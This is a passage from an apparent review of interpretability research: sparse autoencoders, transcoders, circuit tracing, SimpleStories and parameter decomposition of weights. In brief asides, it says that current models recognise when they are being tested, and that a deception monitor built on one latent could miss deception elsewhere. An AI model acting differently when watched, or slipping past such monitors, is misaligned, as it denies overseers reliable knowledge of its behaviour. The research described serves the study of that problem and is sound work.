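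*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) makes the disagreement between runs look less serious. Across several models and SAE designs, the latents that recurred from run to run carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare, superficial patterns in the text. Together, though, they occupied much the same region of activation space in every run, just as two surveyors can describe the same flat field using different axes, one with north and east and the other with north-east and north-west. In such cases the region may well belong to the model, while the individual latents are one of many equally good ways to divide it.

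There is less evidence across different models. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) used SAEs to compare language models and found that the spaces formed by their latents were similar, which is a weaker result than finding the same individual latents in each. For vision, a commenter on Apollo's list reported training SAEs on every layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier that Olah and others once set out to explain completely. The commenter had written a paper on the early layers, focusing on curve detectors, and said the features looked good throughout the network, including the final layer. This is encouraging for one network, but latents that make sense to people may not recur in another SAE, let alone another model.

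### The model or the dataset?

Heimersheim worried mainly that an SAE learns to compress a dataset of activations, which is a different task from the network's. In *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features ...?*, he imagined training a language model on text without Wikipedia, then training an SAE on that model's activations on text with Wikipedia. The SAE would probably find a latent for Wikipedia's citation style. The model never saw that style in training, so nothing would have led it to dedicate a direction to it.

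For example, an SAE trained on a model playing strategy games might find a latent for strategic deception when the model uses a broader feature for power dynamics. A monitor built on that latent would work in those games but miss deception elsewhere.

A method can reconstruct activations well without finding any features, so good reconstruction doesn't show that an SAE's features are the model's own. Heimersheim compared SAEs on a small Pythia model with K-means, a standard method that sorts activations into clusters and replaces each activation with the centre of its cluster. K-means doesn't treat activations as sums of features, but it still explained 72% to 87% of the variance, while SAEs often exceed 90%. Heimersheim then tried random data and got a tentative 70% to 85%, using code he hadn't checked. He considered the comparison neutral, since SAEs did beat clustering.

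He therefore proposed a different test, in which a researcher is given five real SAE latents and five invented directions with similar properties, and tries to tell which are real from the model's behaviour, without using the dataset. This might be possible because a network in superposition has to handle interference. In theory, it should suppress small disturbances and respond more readily to a push along a direction it uses.

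Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Interim research report*, found signs of both in GPT-2. Small changes to an activation had little effect on the output, a pattern they called an activation plateau. Pushing one activation towards another real one changed the output sooner than pushing it in a random direction. By September, Heimersheim was less confident of the second result because further work with a colleague suggested that the choice of baseline explained much of the difference.

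The list mentioned a follow-up in progress, which appeared that September with Heimersheim as a co-author. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built artificial activations out of SAE latents and tested whether GPT-2 responded to them as it does to real ones. They moved real activations from an early layer towards various targets in up to 100 small steps, and recorded the step at which the final layer changed fastest.

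| Target of the push | Average step of fastest change | Difference from real activations |
|---|---|---|
| Another real activation | 41.1 | 0 |
| Latents chosen for similar frequency and similar angles to one another | 43.5 | 0.11 |
| Latents chosen only for similar frequency | 49.6 | 0.28 |
| Random point with the same overall statistics | 52.5 | 0.45 |

The last column gives the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, where 0 means they are identical and 1 means the two distributions don't overlap. Giglemiani and colleagues concluded that the relations between latents matter too, so a real activation isn't just a bag of latents.

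Part of that effect came from distance, because the targets built without regard to angles were further away and took more steps to reach. When the researchers measured each push as a fraction of the distance to its target, matching the angles helped much less. The difference from real activations was 0.22 with matched angles and 0.27 without. Latents picked entirely at random did slightly better than either, at 0.19, and random points did much worse, at 0.62. The evidence that GPT-2 responds differently to combinations of latents than to random points is therefore stronger than the evidence that matching the angles matters.

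The artificial activations failed a second test. When the researchers started from them and moved away, the output changed sooner than it did from real activations. Even the best artificial activations had plateaus no flatter than those around random points. Reconstruction error explained very little of this, so the method for constructing them left out some property of real activations.

This work compared whole activations rather than single directions, so it isn't quite the test Heimersheim asked for. *Feature targeted LLC estimation distinguishes SAE features* measures how altering a network along a single direction affects a quantity related to the network's complexity, and reports that this separates SAE latents from random directions. But random directions are a weak baseline. Heimersheim wanted invented directions that resemble real latents, such as ones that reconstruct the same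 activations equally well.

Other work starts from the model's responses. *Finding features in transformers* searches for directions that need a smaller push than random ones to provoke a response. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* measures the shape of the plateaus' edges and tests this method on a toy network with known features. The signal weakened as the tested directions moved away from the true features, as it should if the method works. If the same holds in large models, the method could provide the independent check that SAEs have lacked.

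### Useful without being unique

Many researchers who accept these results still use SAEs. Paulo and Belrose call the latents a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space, which people can divide into categories and then divide again. Bussmann and colleagues compare this with the natural sciences, where cells and organisms are useful units for different purposes. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and keeping the one that suits the task.

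This defence is sound when someone can check the result separately. A latent that reveals a flaw in a dataset is useful whether or not another SAE would have found the same latent. But the defence doesn't support the hope of certifying that a model never lies, because that requires knowing that the list of latents is complete.

The disagreement is partly about whether "feature" means any direction that helps people describe or steer a model, or a variable that the model itself computes with. SAEs find many features in the first sense, but there is still little evidence that individual latents are features in the second. Heimersheim did not object to SAEs as tools, but he noted that researchers often claim to have found how the model represents the world, and he wanted extra evidence for that claim. He thought real features should be recognisable from the weights. This is one reason parameter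 decomposition starts from the weights.

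## Can a network's computation be traced from input to output?

Even with a correct and complete list of a network's features, researchers would still have to find out which features in one layer produce which features in the next to explain how the network gets from its input to its answer. The projects in Apollo Research's list address this mainly through transcoders, which imitate a layer's computation, and through small models that researchers might be able to understand completely. The team later worked on decomposing networks' weights into parts.

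### Transcoders and attribution graphs

Goldowsky-Dill wanted good public transcoders, better tools for using them (perhaps with a web interface on Neuronpedia), and studies that used them to explain specific behaviours. He also wanted to know how much of the computation passes through error terms. If a layer's output in some direction is 10 and the transcoder predicts 7, the missing 3 is an error term, which nobody can trace back to features.

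Bushnaq proposed giving transcoders a linear bypass. Suppose that a layer, besides its real work, always adds twice some input number to its output. A transcoder needs a pair of opposing latents for this, and the sparsity penalty counts one of them on almost every token. With a bypass, the prediction becomes

ŷ = Df + c + Sx

where the matrix S handles the linear part without a penalty. A commenter on the list asked why a network would contain such linear steps at all, since later layers could absorb them. Whatever the reason, the bypass helps. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, built transcoders of this kind, which they called skip transcoders. These had a lower reconstruction error and were just as interpretable.

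Bushnaq also wanted to penalise connections between transcoders in different layers, so that each latent would depend on only a few others. Two dictionaries of 24,576 latents have about 600 million possible connections, and penalising them all would take a lot of compute. But if only 32 latents are active in each dictionary, only 1,024 connections matter for a given token. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used this sparsity in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained one SAE on a layer's input and another on its output, with a penalty on how strongly the active latents of the first influence those of the second. The connections became much sparser, and the SAEs preserved the model's performance about as well as ordinary ones.

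The largest project of this kind was Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025), in which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues introduced cross-layer transcoders. A latent in these transcoders reads from one layer and can write to every later one. For a single prompt, the researchers drew an attribution graph, where arrows show how much each active latent contributes to the others. Error terms appear as separate points, much as Goldowsky-Dill had wanted. For example, when a model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph led from Dallas through latents for Texas to Austin.

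When transcoders replaced the original layers of an 18-layer test model, it chose the same next word as the original on about half of a varied set of prompts. Anthropic's researchers judged that their graphs gave a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. An open-source library, circuit-tracer, followed in May 2025, with an interface on Neuronpedia. Goldowsky-Dill's entry had also named "greater-than" as a behaviour to explain, in which a model completes a phrase such as "the war lasted from 1732 to 17" with a later year. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* used this task to test cross-layer transcoders on GPT-2 because earlier work had already identified the circuit.

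Nobody from the Apollo team co-wrote the work on skip transcoders, Jacobian SAEs or circuit tracing. Transcoders were already attracting attention in mid-2024, and several groups could have thought of the same next steps independently, so the work's resemblance to the list is weak evidence that the list influenced it.

### Computation spread over several layers

Cross-layer transcoders address cross-layer superposition, a problem Goldowsky-Dill and Sharkey had asked for clear examples of. Bushnaq gave a toy example in the list's comments. It builds on a construction from *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) that computes whether two features are both present.

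If few features are active at once, a network with 1,000 features needs only about 1,000 neurons to detect which pairs are active together, rather than one neuron for each of the 499,500 pairs. Each neuron takes input from a random subset of the features and fires when at least two of them are active. Averaging the outputs of all the neurons whose subsets contain two features, A and B, shows whether both are active.

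Suppose there are 12 such neurons. If A and B are present, all 12 fire and the average is 1. If A and C are present, a neuron fires only if its subset also contains C. If only one of the 12 does, the average is about 0.08, which is small enough to ignore in later steps.

Bushnaq's variant scatters the neurons at random over all the layers. The inputs and the results occupy separate parts of the residual stream (the running total that each layer adds to), so the layers don't disturb one another. With four layers and three of the 12 neurons in each, the true signal grows from 0.25 after the first layer to 1 after the last. If the stray neuron is in the first layer, the false signal stays at 0.08, which is a third of the true signal after the first layer and a twelfth after the last. An SAE trained on an early layer would "probably show you a bunch of half-computed nonsense", Bushnaq wrote,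 although the network as a whole computes every pair correctly.

This shows that cross-layer superposition is possible, but not that real models use it. Bushnaq said the most convincing evidence would be a circuit in a real network whose operations nobody can assign to any single layer.

### Small models to understand completely

Several entries required a model simple enough to explain from start to finish. The usual choice was a model trained on TinyStories, a collection of synthetic children's stories, but Braun considered the stories too formulaic and proposed a replacement. He credited the idea to Noa Nabeshima, an independent researcher. Both later co-authored *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues, 2025), and Braun helped to fund the work. The paper doesn't cite the list, but it is the clearest case of a proposer carrying out his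 own entry.

SimpleStories contains about 2 million stories each in English and Japanese. A language model wrote them, and the researchers varied its instructions to keep it from repeating itself. The instructions for each story specified a theme, topic, style and narrative device, and often the first letter. The most common four-word phrase in the English stories, "took a deep breath", appears in 7.5% of them, while "once upon a time" appears in 59% of the stories in TinyStories.

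Finke and colleagues also trained five models with 1.25 to 35 million parameters. A language model acting as judge rated the larger ones above a TinyStories model with 68 million parameters, but the stories explain only part of the difference. A new tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) with a vocabulary of 4,096 instead of 50,257 raised the 35-million-parameter model's coherence score by about 27 points out of 100. It is less clear whether the new models are easier to interpret, and the researchers acknowledged that nothing yet replaces the judgement of people who work with them.

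One of their tests used bilinear layers, which Sharkey had also proposed studying. An ordinary layer applies a function such as ReLU, which makes its weights hard to interpret. A bilinear layer multiplies two linear functions of its input, so each output is a weighted sum of products of input pairs, and researchers can read these weights without running the model. In a one-layer model trained on TinyStories, the strongest link between tokens ran from the start of a story to "once". About 6% to 10% of the unusually strong links involved stray characters left by errors in the data. Sharkey co-authored a separate paper on this approach in October 2024. The approach requires a model built with bilinear layers, which most language models don't have.

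### Taking the weights apart

The Apollo team chose parameter decomposition. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) explained in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* why they had moved away from SAEs. Besides reconstruction errors and feature splitting, they pointed out that SAEs give no reason to expect sparse connections between latents, so even a simple layer might need a very long description. SAEs also don't explain the geometry of the latents, such as why the latent for Einstein points partly in the direction of physics. Braun and colleagues suspected that the network applies its physics-related computations to anything in that direction.

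They therefore looked for the computations themselves, as components of the weights. The components should add up to the original weights, the network should need few of them for any one input, and each should be as simple as possible. The toy layer for French, code and dates shows what this means. Its weights turn three feature strengths into two numbers, using one column for each feature:

| | French | Code | Dates |
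|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | (1, 0) | (−0.5, 0.87) | (−0.5, −0.87) |
| French component | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Code component | (0, 0) | (−0.5, 0.87) | (0, 0) |
| Dates component | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (−0.5, −0.87) |

The three components add up to the original weights. For a French text with no code or dates, only the French component affects the output, because the other two multiply zeros. Each component has rank one, meaning it reads from one direction and writes to one direction, which is as simple as a non-zero matrix can be. Standard matrix methods such as singular value decomposition would find at most two components here, because the layer has only two dimensions.

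This approach also suggests an answer to Sharkey's question on the list, "What is a feature?" Braun and colleagues proposed that a feature is a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. "Cat or car" would then be a feature only if the network had a mechanism dedicated to that combination.

Their first method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, used gradients to estimate how much each component affected the output. It then ran the network with only the most important components and trained them to reproduce the original output. On toy networks that stored five features in two dimensions, or 40 in ten, the components pointed in almost exactly the right directions, with cosine similarities of at least 0.996. But they were about 6% to 11% too small, which resembles the shrinkage in SAEs.

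A harder test used a network that seemed to compute 100 functions with only 50 neurons. The method largely separated the functions, even when the neurons were split between two layers, though some components mixed two functions. Bhagat and colleagues (2025) later found in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* that this network's advantage came from an unintended mixing of its inputs and disappeared when they removed the mixing. The decomposition may still describe that network correctly, but the test is weaker evidence about computation in superposition than it first seemed.

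The method also required too much computation and was too sensitive to its settings for use on real models. Its successor, stochastic parameter decomposition, split each weight matrix into rank-one pieces, which take much less memory, and replaced the gradient estimates with a small network that predicts which pieces are needed for a given input. To check the predictions, training removes random amounts of the supposedly unneeded pieces and measures whether the output changes.

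### Why the removals have to be adversarial

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues argued in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) that removing components at random is too lenient a test of a decomposition. Suppose a layer doubles a number. A bad decomposition might consist of three components that each double it, one for news, one for fiction and one for code, plus a fourth that multiplies it by −4. These add up to the original weight, since 2 + 2 + 2 − 4 = 2. Each text needs only one component, and all four are simple, but the network contains nothing specific to news, fiction or code.

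This trick fails if the output must stay the same under every combination of removals. On a news text, keeping the fiction component as well would multiply the number by 4 instead of 2. The same requirement should prevent feature splitting. But random removals can miss a damaging combination. If the output changes only when 20 particular pieces are all removed, and each has a 50% chance of removal, random trials find the problem about once in a million tries. The new method, adversarial parameter decomposition, searches for the removals that do the most damage and trains the components to keep the output the same despite them.

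Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They found about 10,000 pieces in use, and an average token needed 205 of them. When they allowed up to eight times as many pieces, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas transcoders used nearly every available latent. This is good evidence against feature splitting, at least in this model.

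The method also works on attention, which transcoders for ordinary layers don't cover. A pair of pieces made several attention heads (units that each move information between tokens) attend to recent tokens. Removing one piece sharply reduced this behaviour across the heads, so studying single heads would have revealed only part of the mechanism.

When each method was trained in its usual way, the new one predicted text better than transcoders for a given number of active parts. That advantage disappeared when the researchers trained the methods on the same objectives, although the new method still did better when the test differed from the training. Its reconstruction is also far from perfect, since with only the needed pieces, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 12% of its training.

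### A circuit for one pronoun

On the prompt "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the fewest pieces of the model that could produce "her" on their own, and found six. When they also required the answer to survive adversarial removals of the other pieces, they kept 150.

| Pieces kept | Probability of "her" with the rest removed | With random partial removal of the rest | With the most damaging removal found |
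|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

Four of the six pieces carry the information that a princess is female forward to the word "lost", and the other two respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely. Together they also predict "her" after "The lady lost", but they give it a higher probability than the full model does because they leave out the parts that make other words more likely. Bushnaq and colleagues think the same flaw affects much of the earlier research on circuits, which also judged a circuit mainly by whether it works when everything else is switched off.

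The larger circuit isn't a complete explanation, and the researchers didn't try to understand all 150 pieces. Their graphs show how strongly one piece influences another but not the exact calculation, so nobody could compute the answer from a graph alone. The decomposition as a whole also becomes much less accurate under a longer search for damaging removals. The difference between the model's predictions and the original's, measured by KL divergence, rose from 0.83 after 20 search steps to 40 after 320. Complete robustness may not be desirable, since an adversary can exploit meaningless noise in unused parts, but the researchers don't know how much robustness is enough.

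### What the theory contributes

Bushnaq's theory entries on the list are directly relevant to this method. In one, he asked for an extension of computation in superposition beyond true-or-false values. In October 2024, Bushnaq and Jake Mendel showed how to pack many small networks, each doing an arbitrary task, into one large network, as long as only a few are needed at once. The number of small networks that fit grows with the number of weights, not neurons, which suggests how many components a decomposition could find. The theory also implies that components must be simple to avoid interfering with one another, which was one reason for the move to rank-one pieces. A revised version, *Circuits in Superposition 2*, assumes that each small network can tolerate some noise while inactive, but doesn't explain how.

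Other entries drew on singular learning theory, which studies how far a network's weights can change without affecting its performance. Parameter decomposition looks for directions in which the weights can change without affecting the output on some inputs, even if the same changes affect it on others. Braun and colleagues hoped that the local learning coefficient, a quantity from singular learning theory, might provide a measure of simplicity that doesn't depend on how a computation is spread over layers. Bushnaq and colleagues still had no such measure in 2026.

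### Is complete understanding the right goal?

Nanda's December 2025 post questioned whether such work is worth the effort. The Google DeepMind team had been disappointed by progress towards full reverse-engineering, and current models already behaved in ways that matter for safety, such as recognising that they were being tested. Nanda recommended starting from a concrete problem, trying the simplest method first and measuring whether interpretability helps.

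Parameter decomposition doesn't yet do well by that standard. Bushnaq and colleagues edited one piece by hand so that the model would finish emoticons with an "o". The edit worked, but ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects. With only ten examples, fine-tuning did less damage than the edit to nearby text but more to text in general. The researchers had picked this task because the model seemed to have a few pieces devoted to it.

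Leo Gao defended the larger goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), arguing that the field was steadily finding simpler and more faithful circuits. The pronoun experiment is another reason to pursue that goal. The six-piece circuit would have passed a practical test, since it gave the right answer and worked on a similar prompt, yet it omitted most of what the model was doing. Predictions of the model's behaviour based on that circuit could easily be wrong in unfamiliar situations.

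How much this matters depends on the use. A monitor for harmful requests can be useful without a full account of the model, as long as people can test it on realistic cases, and Nanda's approach is more promising for that purpose. Ruling out a hidden behaviour that no test has triggered is much harder, and would probably require something close to the complete understanding that the Apollo team wanted. Parameter decomposition is a serious attempt at that, but its researchers have not yet fully explained how a very small model produces a single pronoun.
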